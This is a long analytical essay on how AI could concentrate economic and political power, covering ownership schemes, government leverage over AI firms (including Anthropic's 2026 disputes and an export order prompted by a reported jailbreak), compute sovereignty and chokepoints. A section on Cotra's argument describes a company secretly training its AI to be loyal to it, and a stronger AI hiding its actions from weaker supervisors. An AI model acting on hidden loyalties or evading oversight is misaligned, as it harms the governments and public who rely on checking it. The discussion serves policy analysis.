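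Under universal basic capital, which Julian Le Grand has advocated, each citizen would own a stake personally. If people were allowed to sell their stakes, ownership could become concentrated. Russia gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies between 1992 and 1994, and many sold theirs cheaply. Managers and a few investors gained control of the most valuable companies. A ban on sales would prevent this, but it would stop poor people from using their stake in an emergency.

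The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise that AI companies would make in advance to give away part of any enormous profits. For example, a company might promise 20% of any profit above 1% of world output. If world output is $120 trillion, that threshold is $1.2 trillion, so a company with a yearly profit of $2.2 trillion would owe $200 billion, or about $24 for each person in the world. Companies give up almost nothing by making the promise while such profits are unlikely, but by the time a company owes large sums, it is powerful enough to resist paying.

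OpenAI's history shows how such promises can change. It originally capped its investors' returns, with any profit above the cap going to its non-profit. Drago and Laine noted in April 2025 that OpenAI was trying to remove the cap, and it did so when it reorganised that October. The non-profit received a large block of shares instead.

None of these schemes guarantees citizens any control. *The Social Contract OpenAI Wrote Without You* criticises OpenAI's plan on these grounds, arguing that the plan would share the gains from AI more than the power. A public fund might hold non-voting shares, like Anthropic's Class N. If its shares did carry votes, the fund's managers would cast them for the whole population, which could give a few officials a great deal of economic power.

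People without control can still benefit from an income for many years, as Gulf citizens have, but they depend on whoever pays it. When oil prices fell in 2020, the Saudi government stopped a monthly allowance for state employees and tripled the sales tax, and Saudis had no election in which to object. Democracies also cut such payments. In 2016 the governor of Alaska halved residents' yearly dividend from the state's oil fund, and the state's highest court upheld the cut. Two years later, Alaskans elected a governor who had promised larger dividends.

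Alaskans could do this because officials there accept the result of an election. Legal title to a share would protect citizens somewhat better than a yearly payment. A government would have to take the share away openly, and a court could order its return, although someone would still have to carry out the order.

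## Governments and AI companies, and who can overrule whom

Property rights depend on the officials who enforce them. In his lecture *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), Max Weber defined the state as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. Others, such as data centre guards, may use force only as far as the state allows. On this view, an AI company can keep its chips and model weights because the police will stop others from taking them, but the police could also seize them for the state.

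The political scientist Charles Lindblom explained why governments seldom want to go that far. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that companies in a market economy make decisions that everyone depends on, such as what to build and how many people to hire. A government can forbid a company to pollute a river, but it can't easily order the company to open a factory, so it has to make the factory worth building. Voters blame politicians for unemployment, so politicians give business much of what it wants before any lobbyist asks. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business.

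David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that this advantage varies. American companies lost many fights over pollution and consumer safety between the mid-1960s and mid-1970s, then regained influence when the economy weakened and politicians worried about investment. AI companies should therefore have the most influence when growth depends on their spending. That spending is now approaching $1 trillion a year, so a president who frightened the industry could damage the whole economy.

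### How a government can override an owner

The law gives both the American and Chinese governments several ways to overrule an AI company. The table lists the main ones and the limits on each.

| Means | Limits in the United States | Limits in China |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing: requiring permission for a sale or release | Congress must grant the power, though courts have little say over export licences | Few legal limits, but strict rules slow China's own developers |
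| Procurement: choosing what the state buys | Officials may choose suppliers but not punish them for their opinions | The state needs a good enough alternative |
| Compulsory orders: making a company supply something | The Defense Production Act lets the president put government orders first, but may not let him change the product | Intelligence and mobilisation laws require companies to help, but unwilling staff may do poor work |
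| Equity stakes: buying part of the company | The government needs money and usually the company's consent | Companies can hardly refuse, but interference may deter investors |
| Prosecution | Prosecutors need evidence and must persuade independent courts, which can take years | The Communist Party oversees the courts, but fear may drive founders and money abroad |
| Nationalisation: taking the whole company | The president needs authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires fair compensation | The constitution promises compensation, but the state largely decides how much |

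American courts have enforced some of these limits even in wartime. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June by six votes to three, because Congress had not given him the power to seize the mills.

Chinese owners have less protection from their government. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they stopped a share sale worth about $37 billion by Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, and the following year they fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. In 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant, cutting his share of the votes from over half to about 6%. Yet in February 2025, with the economy weak, President Xi Jinping invited Ma and other business leaders to a meeting and encouraged them to invest. The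 government could overrule any owner, but it still wanted the investment that Lindblom said only companies could provide.

### When the state becomes an owner

A large stake doesn't necessarily give a government more control than a small one. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly by converting grants it had already promised. It got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters. In 2021 a Chinese state investor bought only 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, but gained the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors.

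Fully nationalising a leading AI company would be expensive in the United States. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* values Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, based on the price of its November share sale. The federal government collected roughly $5.2 trillion in the 2025 fiscal year, so compensating the shareholders would take more than a quarter of a year's revenue. The government could borrow the money or wait for the share price to fall. It would acquire the company's weights, contracts and offices, but the researchers might leave, and other companies own much of the computing hardware.

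Governments can get much of what they want without owning anything. Two disputes between Anthropic and the US government in 2026 show the extent of this power.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million over two years. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It thought Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. This account comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's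 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides agree on most of it.

On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, treating the company as essential to national security rather than a danger to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

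The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon and Google both have military contracts, and they owned most of the chips Anthropic was then renting. Taken literally, Hegseth's order would have stopped them from renting Anthropic the chips it needed to train models and serve customers. A developer that owned its data centres would have been less vulnerable.

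Hegseth's formal decision of 3 March was narrower, excluding Anthropic from supplying the department's sensitive computer systems, directly or through contractors. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract language and told him, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws that had to be challenged in different courts. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The United States was fighting Iran, and the military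 used Claude in that war even after the talks had collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The law at issue concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, alter an installed model or switch it off. Lin found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them. She accepted that the department could buy its AI from whomever it liked.

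The Washington court reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. The law it applied covers "any person" who might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motives. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic could enforce its contract terms through training, so the department could reasonably fear that a defence system would fail to act when needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, objecting that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes both opinions.

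Katsas had a point, because a trained refusal stays in the model even when the developer has no access to it. But the department tests each model before using it and could probably find most refusals in advance. Amodei had also offered to help it move to another supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, defends the department but accepts that a company may decline to do business with it. He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason for the department to stop buying from Anthropic, but a weak reason to stop every military contractor from dealing with the company.

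On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

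For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider ban. Contractors that use Claude throughout their business still have the practical problem of keeping it out of their work for the department. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the department was about to finish moving its classified work to other suppliers. Michael was still calling Anthropic a supply chain risk on 20 November, the day after its shares began trading.

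Anthropic's ownership of Claude gave it the right to refuse, and the department never made it hand over an unrestricted model. In Bachrach and Baratz's terms, the department used force without getting Anthropic to comply, like the sentry in their example who shoots the stranger. The department may have had more influence on other companies, which saw what could happen if they refused. Hegseth could do without Claude because, as he told Anthropic at the February meeting, many other suppliers had raised no such objections. If Claude had been the only model good enough, he would have had more reason to use the Defense Production Act and less reason to drive the company away.

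### The June order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In June 2026 Anthropic offered one new model in two versions. Fable 5 was available to the public, with safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was the same model without some of those safeguards, and only selected organisations could use it, mainly for cybersecurity.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department. The National Law Review's *AI Company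 Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. It said that in the example it had seen, the model was asked to read some code and fix the flaws. According to Anthropic, these flaws were minor and already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026). This is Anthropic's account, and the government has not published enough for outsiders to judge how dangerous the technique was.

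Two weeks later the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had agreed to strengthen its cybersecurity safeguards and cooperate more closely with the government, MeriTalk reports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Bove (2026).

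Anthropic owned the weights throughout, but it could not sell its most advanced model to the public for 18 days. No judge reviewed the order during that time. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, companies can't challenge most export decisions under the law normally used to challenge agency decisions, but they can still bring constitutional claims. Even a company likely to win in court might prefer to negotiate, because the first final ruling in the Department of War case took more than five months.

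Lindblom's distinction between forbidding and commanding helps to explain why the government had more success in June than in February. Anthropic could refuse to supply what the government wanted in February, but in June the government wanted it to stop, which a letter could achieve. Anthropic could replace the department with other customers, but only the United States government could license its exports from the country. Anthropic might have agreed to better safeguards anyway, so the government's power over that decision, by Dahl's measure, could be smaller than the sequence of events suggests.

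While one part of the government was treating Anthropic as a security risk, others relied on the company's help with security. In April, according to press reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using an earlier Mythos model, and the White House held talks with Amodei about working together.

### Where companies keep the upper hand

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee to oversee them. NDTV Profit reported that the accord was voluntary and had no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, but a court could not fine it.

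Lindblom would expect a government to prefer promises to orders when it wants an industry to keep investing. But the accord is weak evidence that the companies had blocked stricter rules, because they wouldn't need much power to avoid rules that a president didn't want. Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a hoax, and more than a thousand of the companies' employees had asked for government action that summer.

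Companies also try to influence who makes the rules. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million to support candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour strict regulation. The two sides' spending partly offsets, so the combined total would overstate the industry's influence. However, candidates may come to think that they need the support of one AI company or another to win.

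Lobbying has had mixed results. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a safety bill that much of the industry opposed, but he signed a milder one a year later. Several large technology companies supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. That December Trump signed an order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws in court.

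Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then led a programme of cuts across the federal government. After the two quarrelled in June 2025, Trump suggested cancelling Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, then the only American spacecraft regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that the government couldn't do without most of them. Musk's election spending didn't prevent the quarrel, but the government's dependence on his rockets seems to have protected SpaceX from the consequences.

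Ukraine depended even more heavily on SpaceX. After Russia invaded in 2022, the Ukrainian army used the company's Starlink satellites for much of its communication. That September Ukraine asked SpaceX to provide coverage near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and Musk refused. He later said he didn't want SpaceX to take part in a major escalation of the war. No contract settled whether Ukraine was entitled to this coverage, so the owner decided, as Grossman and Hart's theory predicts.

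SpaceX could make this decision because it ran the satellites. Anthropic has no such control over copies of Claude on the Department of War's systems. A government that keeps its own copy of a model therefore depends less on the developer than one that sends requests to the developer's data centre, at least until it needs a newer version. In 2023 the US government signed a contract for Starlink services in Ukraine, and it has ordered a separate military network called Starshield. A rich government can buy or contract for control in advance, but in 2022 Ukraine had little time and no comparable alternative.

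### A technopolar order

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies had become powers in international politics alongside states. He claimed they exercised a kind of sovereignty over digital space because they wrote its rules and decided who could use it. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, for example, Facebook and Twitter suspended a sitting president's accounts without an order from a court or Congress.

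Bremmer distinguished between companies that depend on open world markets, companies that align themselves with their home government, and founders who hope technology will replace much of what governments do. He considered futures in which each of these prevailed. A company may fit more than one description. SpaceX, for example, sells internet access across the world and launches American spy satellites, while its founder wants to settle Mars.

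Stephen Walt, a scholar of international relations, replied in *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021) that states still control territory, raise taxes and command armies, and that people feel a loyalty to countries that they don't feel to companies. In June 2026, one letter was enough to make a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars withdraw its best product worldwide, which supports Walt. The Starlink case supports Bremmer, though the government that could not get what it wanted was Ukraine's. A company may obey its home government and still overrule a foreign one that needs its services.

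In *The Technopolar Paradox* (2025), Bremmer put more weight on technology companies and governments merging their power. In this version it matters less who can overrule whom, because the same small group may influence both. (Whether such an alliance could seize power outright is a question for later.)

### The East India Company

The English East India Company is the best-known precedent for a company with the powers of a state. Queen Elizabeth I gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia in 1600. Its soldiers later defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies, and in 1765 he granted the company the right to collect taxes in Bengal and nearby provinces. By 1803 its army had nearly 200,000 men, according to William Dalrymple's *The Anarchy* (2019).

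The British state took control of the company in stages. Famine in Bengal and the cost of the company's wars helped leave it unable to pay its debts, and in 1773 Parliament lent it £1.4 million in exchange for some power to supervise it. From 1784 a government board could direct its political decisions. Parliament ended the company's monopoly of trade with India in 1813 and its remaining commercial business in 1833. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over its territory and army. The shareholders no longer had control, but they continued to receive a guaranteed dividend of 10.5% a year, largely from Indian taxes, until the government bought them out in the 1870s.

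The comparison suggests that a government may tolerate a powerful company while it brings in money, then take more control whenever the company needs rescuing or causes a disaster. Several AI developers have promised to buy far more computing than they can pay for with their current cash. If one of them failed, a government could ask for shares or board seats in return for help, just as Parliament asked for supervision in return for its help.

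AI companies have no army or power to tax, and their largest data centres are within reach of their home governments. The East India Company was harder for its government to control because letters between London and Calcutta took around six months by sea, so ministers usually learned of a war after it had started. The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic the same day. The East India Company also used its army against Indian states and never against Britain, so its history shows that a company can conquer other countries with its home government's permission, but not that it can defeat that government.

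### Could a leading AI company overpower nations?

In *Could a company overpower nations?* (June 2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that a company might gain power even over its home government. Cotra's premise is that people will need AI to protect themselves from AI, much as the police need cars to catch criminals who drive. Software companies already use AI to find flaws before attackers do, and Cotra expects auditors, the police and eventually the armed forces to depend on it in the same way.

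Governments can also defend themselves without AI. They can cut the electricity to a data centre, block its owner's bank accounts or arrest its managers. These measures would be hard for even a very capable AI to overcome as long as it ran in a few large buildings on American soil. But officials would need to recognise the danger while they could still act, and they might hesitate to switch off a system that also ran their hospitals and air defences.

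Cotra next argues that one company could pull far ahead. The top developers are now within months of each other, so customers can choose among them. If AI greatly accelerates AI research, the same gap in time will mean a much larger gap in ability. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a company with a three-month lead scores about 19% higher than its rival. If the measure doubles every month, the same lead gives the company eight times its rival's score.

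The evidence so far supports a much smaller effect. METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, which in the example would increase the advantage from 19% to about 41%. Chip shortages could also slow the leader, and staff who move to rivals take ideas with them. But METR measured a period when people still directed nearly all the research, while Cotra is describing what might happen once they no longer need to.

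Cotra argues that if one company's AI became far better than everything else, no rival system or human institution could reliably check it, and we would have to rely "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude". Whether this is right depends on what the checking involves. A weaker system can sometimes supervise a stronger one, as a referee can enforce the rules on a better player. Supervision is much harder when the stronger system can hide what it does, because the supervisor has to detect a violation before acting on it.

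The company would then have two routes to power. It could sell its AI to the army and police while secretly training it to be loyal to the company or its chief executive. Or it could keep the AI to itself and use it to design weapons that threatened the US military. Secret training would probably require several employees to keep quiet, and selling to the military would let officials test the model. Keeping the AI private avoids these tests, but a company can't build many weapons without factories, materials and suppliers, and some of the suppliers would notice.

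Katsas's September opinion rests on a milder form of Cotra's worry about divided loyalty. Anthropic had trained its restrictions into Claude openly, whereas Cotra worries about a supplier secretly changing its model to benefit itself.

A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, fully or in part, and decide what the models should value. The June order makes this plausible, since the government changed a company's safeguards without buying a share. Nationalisation would answer Cotra's question about companies but leave power just as concentrated, because an official who could set the values of every frontier model would hold at least as much power as the chief executive she fears.

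Cotra considers keeping several companies equally advanced, but she thinks a closer race would leave them less time to make their models safe, and she doubts officials could control the race so precisely. She is more interested in two rules, with an outside body to check that companies follow them. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep a secret advantage. They would also have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop anyone from secretly changing this.

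Both rules would have caused trouble in 2026. A model that obeys the law must sometimes judge for itself whether an order is lawful, and the Department of War wanted its own officials to make that judgement. The rule on sales conflicts with security when a model can help attackers break into computers, which is why Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to so few customers. The June order had the opposite effect to the one Cotra wants. It kept the public from using Fable 5 for more than two weeks, but it didn't stop Anthropic's American staff from using it to build the next model.

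## Rivalry among states and concentration inside them

The June order on Anthropic's models sorted people by nationality, including the company's own foreign engineers. This makes more sense if power from AI belongs to countries than if it belongs to whoever directs the work, because a foreign engineer in San Francisco may do more for American AI than most Americans do. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether to study countries or those who hold power inside them.

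### Counting states and studying workplaces

Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) treats states as the units that matter. He defined the structure of international politics by its ordering principle, the differences between its units, and the distribution of capabilities across them (adambrown.info, *Waltz theory of international politics*). The ordering principle is anarchy, meaning that no authority stands above states. Because no state can be certain of rescue, each has to provide for its own security, and they all end up doing much the same things. Over time, therefore, the structure changes mainly in each state's share of capabilities such as population, wealth and armed strength.

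Realists such as Waltz would measure AI power by each country's share of the world's chips, electricity and researchers. By that measure AI is bipolar, as Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power*, because the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else. Middle powers such as India, Japan and the Gulf states hope to change this by becoming strong in one part of the supply chain. Waltz (2000) argued that competition among several powers is more complicated than competition between two, because each is less certain how strong the others are. If he was right, the middle powers' success would spread capabilities but also make miscalculation more likely.

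Robert Cox, a Canadian scholar who had spent many years at the International Labour Organization, started from the workplace. In *Production, Power, and World Order* (1987) he asked who directs the work, who does it and who gets the proceeds. He argued that these relations of production give some groups the means to shape the state, and that the strongest states then shape the world order. In nineteenth-century Britain, for example, manufacturers who employed wage workers wanted cheap food and foreign markets. They won the repeal of the tariffs on grain in 1846, and British loans and warships helped spread free trade abroad.

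Cox did not think production decides everything. Governments also create labour markets and break strikes, and *Robert W. Cox and Critical Theory of International Relations* notes that, in his theory, change can begin with material conditions, ideas or institutions.

Suppose two countries each have a million AI chips. In one, thousands of companies with ten million employees in total use them, and in the other a single company with a staff of fifty runs them all. A realist would count the two countries as equal, but Cox would expect them to have different governments and different foreign policies, because the second government has only one company to please and few workers to fear. He would watch wages, strikes, which companies the finance ministry listens to, and alliances between owners in different countries.

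Waltz held that states copy whatever makes their rivals successful, so very different countries come to behave alike. If the country with fifty staff began to win, others would feel pressure to organise themselves the same way. Waltz paid little attention to the effect on citizens, but his argument gives one reason why rivalry between states could change who has power inside them.

### The nationality of a data centre

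Even a realist has to decide which country a data centre belongs to. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu propose three tests: the country it stands in, its owner's nationality and its chip supplier's nationality. They applied the tests to nine large public cloud providers with about 70% of the world market, counting cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. The 132 regions with AI chips were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips suitable for training models.

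| | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regions on its territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) |
| AI regions its companies run | 87 | 39 | 6 |
| Has its own supplier of AI chips | Yes | Yes | No |

The second row comes from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, and the third from Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. *The World's AI Compute Hubs* also reports that American companies supply over 95% of AI chips. At most 26 of the 87 American-run regions are in the United States, so at least 61 are abroad. Foreign companies run at least 21 of the EU's 27 regions.

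Researchers estimate that the United States has around 75% of total high-performance computing power and the EU less than 5%. The EU looks slightly ahead in the census, which counts locations. The census records which chips each provider offers in each region but not how many, a limit that OECD's *The geography of AI compute* acknowledges, so a small region counts as much as an enormous one. It also leaves out data centres that companies keep for their own use, such as Meta's.

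In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) collected data on 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion, and weighted them by the money invested. American companies operate 18% of the projects, but those projects account for 48% of the total value. Among projects meant for AI, the American share of value is 56%. The researchers could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total. Without those, the overall American share rises from 48% to 75%. The data end in 2024, and the researchers think they missed much of what Chinese companies operate.

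When an American company operates a data centre abroad, two governments can give orders about it. Under international law, a state can claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its citizens and companies do abroad. French inspectors can enter Microsoft's buildings near Paris and French police can close them, while the American government can put pressure on Microsoft's managers in Washington state. In June 2025 a legal director of Microsoft France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that American authorities would never obtain French citizens' data without French approval.

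Many governments now pay for what they call sovereign AI, meaning AI infrastructure under their own control. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) finds that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects it tracks. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after April 2026, though some may have undisclosed ones. Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI also sell sovereignty packages. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* concludes that these packages give governments more control at home but often only change the form of their dependence. GZERO Media cites an estimate that Europe would need close to $600 billion over ten years for sovereignty in cloud computing and AI.

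### What a year's delay costs

Governments that want data centres in their country have to attract companies that could build elsewhere. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), models how much the same 100-megawatt data centre would be worth in ten countries. The model counts costs, taxes and revenue over 12 years and gives the data centre a final value of eight times its average yearly earnings. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion. The table shows how much of that value the owner would lose in different circumstances.

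| Change | Loss to the owner of an American data centre |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, 60% of it passed on to buyers | $172 million |

The paper concludes that speed matters most. The authors estimate that a large project takes about 22 months from approval to first operation in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 42 in Germany. The Emirates therefore rank first and Germany last. A one-year delay would move the United States from second place to fifth. These estimates exclude the effects of the war with Iran, which struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026. If the war delayed construction by a year and raised building and insurance costs, the Emirates would fall to sixth.

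Much of the main result follows from the model's assumption that future income loses about 6% of its value for each year of delay. At that rate, $10 billion that arrives a year late loses about $570 million in value, almost exactly the model's estimate. At 3% the loss would be about $290 million, although a lower rate would change the other rows too. The model also assumes that each chip initially rents for $10 an hour, is in use 70% of the time and lasts four years, and that customers pay the same in every country. If revenue were 5% higher, the data centre would be worth 8.5% more, over twice the Emirates' 3.5% advantage over the United States.

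China isn't among the ten countries. The model can help explain why a company would choose Texas over Frankfurt, but the paper's warning that slow democracies could fall behind China rests on other evidence, which is mixed. China generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it produced only 1–4% as many AI chips as America in 2025, so it already has more than enough power for every chip it can make. Faster grid connections would not help it much until it had more chips.

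The authors compare countries that host compute to members of the oil cartel OPEC. They think that even a country with a single-digit share of the world's supply could do real damage by threatening to switch it off. But a government that carried out such a threat would probably never get another data centre, and the foreign company could retaliate by withholding new versions of its models.

### Watching a network and cutting others off

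The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described this kind of pressure in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Economic networks tend to develop hubs that most traffic passes through, because each new user wants to connect where others already are. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect"). Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian service that carries messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under pressure from the United States and Europe.

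Britain had done both with the telegraph a century earlier. British companies owned over half of the world's undersea cables, and Reddy describes how the "All-Red Line" linked the empire through stations on British territory. When war began in August 1914, Britain cut Germany's cables and forced its messages onto routes where the British could read them. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent a telegram offering Mexico an alliance against the United States. It travelled on an American diplomatic cable that passed through London, where British codebreakers read it, and its publication helped to bring the United States into the war. Britain's advantage shrank as radio spread and other countries laid their own cables.

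American controls on AI chips have mostly worked by cutting off China's supply. The United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, so it can forbid TSMC in Taiwan to supply a Chinese customer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. The controls are much less useful for monitoring where chips go. Officials can see from licence applications who wants to buy chips, but may lose track of them once a dealer in a third country has them. Some members of Congress want to require chips that can report their location.

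The government has also changed its policy repeatedly. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to satisfy earlier rules. The government reversed the ban in July, and in December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H200. Nvidia had lobbied for the sales, while Dario Amodei of Anthropic had argued publicly against them. A realist would find it hard to explain why the national interest changed so often in one year, while Cox would look at which American companies had influence with the president.

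China has a chokepoint of its own in rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose uses include magnets for electric motors and missiles. It refines about 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets that contain them. Ford had to close a factory in Chicago for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. Chinese officials also asked applicants for details of their products and customers, so China can use the licences to monitor foreign industry as well as to restrict its supplies.

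In October 2025 China announced that even foreign-made products would need a licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. This resembled the American rule on chips made abroad. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. After he met Xi Jinping on 30 October, China suspended the new rules for a year, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export blacklist to thousands of subsidiaries. China's April licensing requirements stayed in force. That summer, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already linked the sale of H20 chips to the supply of magnets.

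Farrell and Newman's theory explains both sets of controls well, but their early examples involved one strong state and a target that could not retaliate. When each side holds a chokepoint, as in Emerson's case of two companies that depend heavily on each other, both can force concessions but would find it hard to carry out their threats. The side whose chokepoint lasts longer will gain an advantage. After China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60% over the following decade. China may need more than a decade to replace ASML's machines, but it has been spending heavily on the attempt.

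### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country that led in AI might not need to cut anyone off if its economy simply grew much faster than everyone else's. Suppose it begins with 26% of world output and grows by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 3%. At the start it produces 26/74, or 0.35, times as much as everyone else together. To have 90% of world output it must produce nine times as much, so the ratio has to rise by a factor of 25.6. Each year multiplies the ratio by 1.30/1.03, which gives

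years = ln(25.6) ÷ ln(1.30/1.03) ≈ 14

If the country grew by 10% a year instead, it would need about 49 years. In the 14-year case, its economy becomes 39 times as large, and the rest of the world still becomes 50% richer. A realist would say that the other countries had lost nearly all their influence, though economists might say that nobody had lost anything.

The calculation depends heavily on whether other countries can copy the leader. If they learned to grow by 20% a year, the leader would need about 41 years to reach a 90% share. If they matched its 30% growth after five years, its share would stop rising at 53%.

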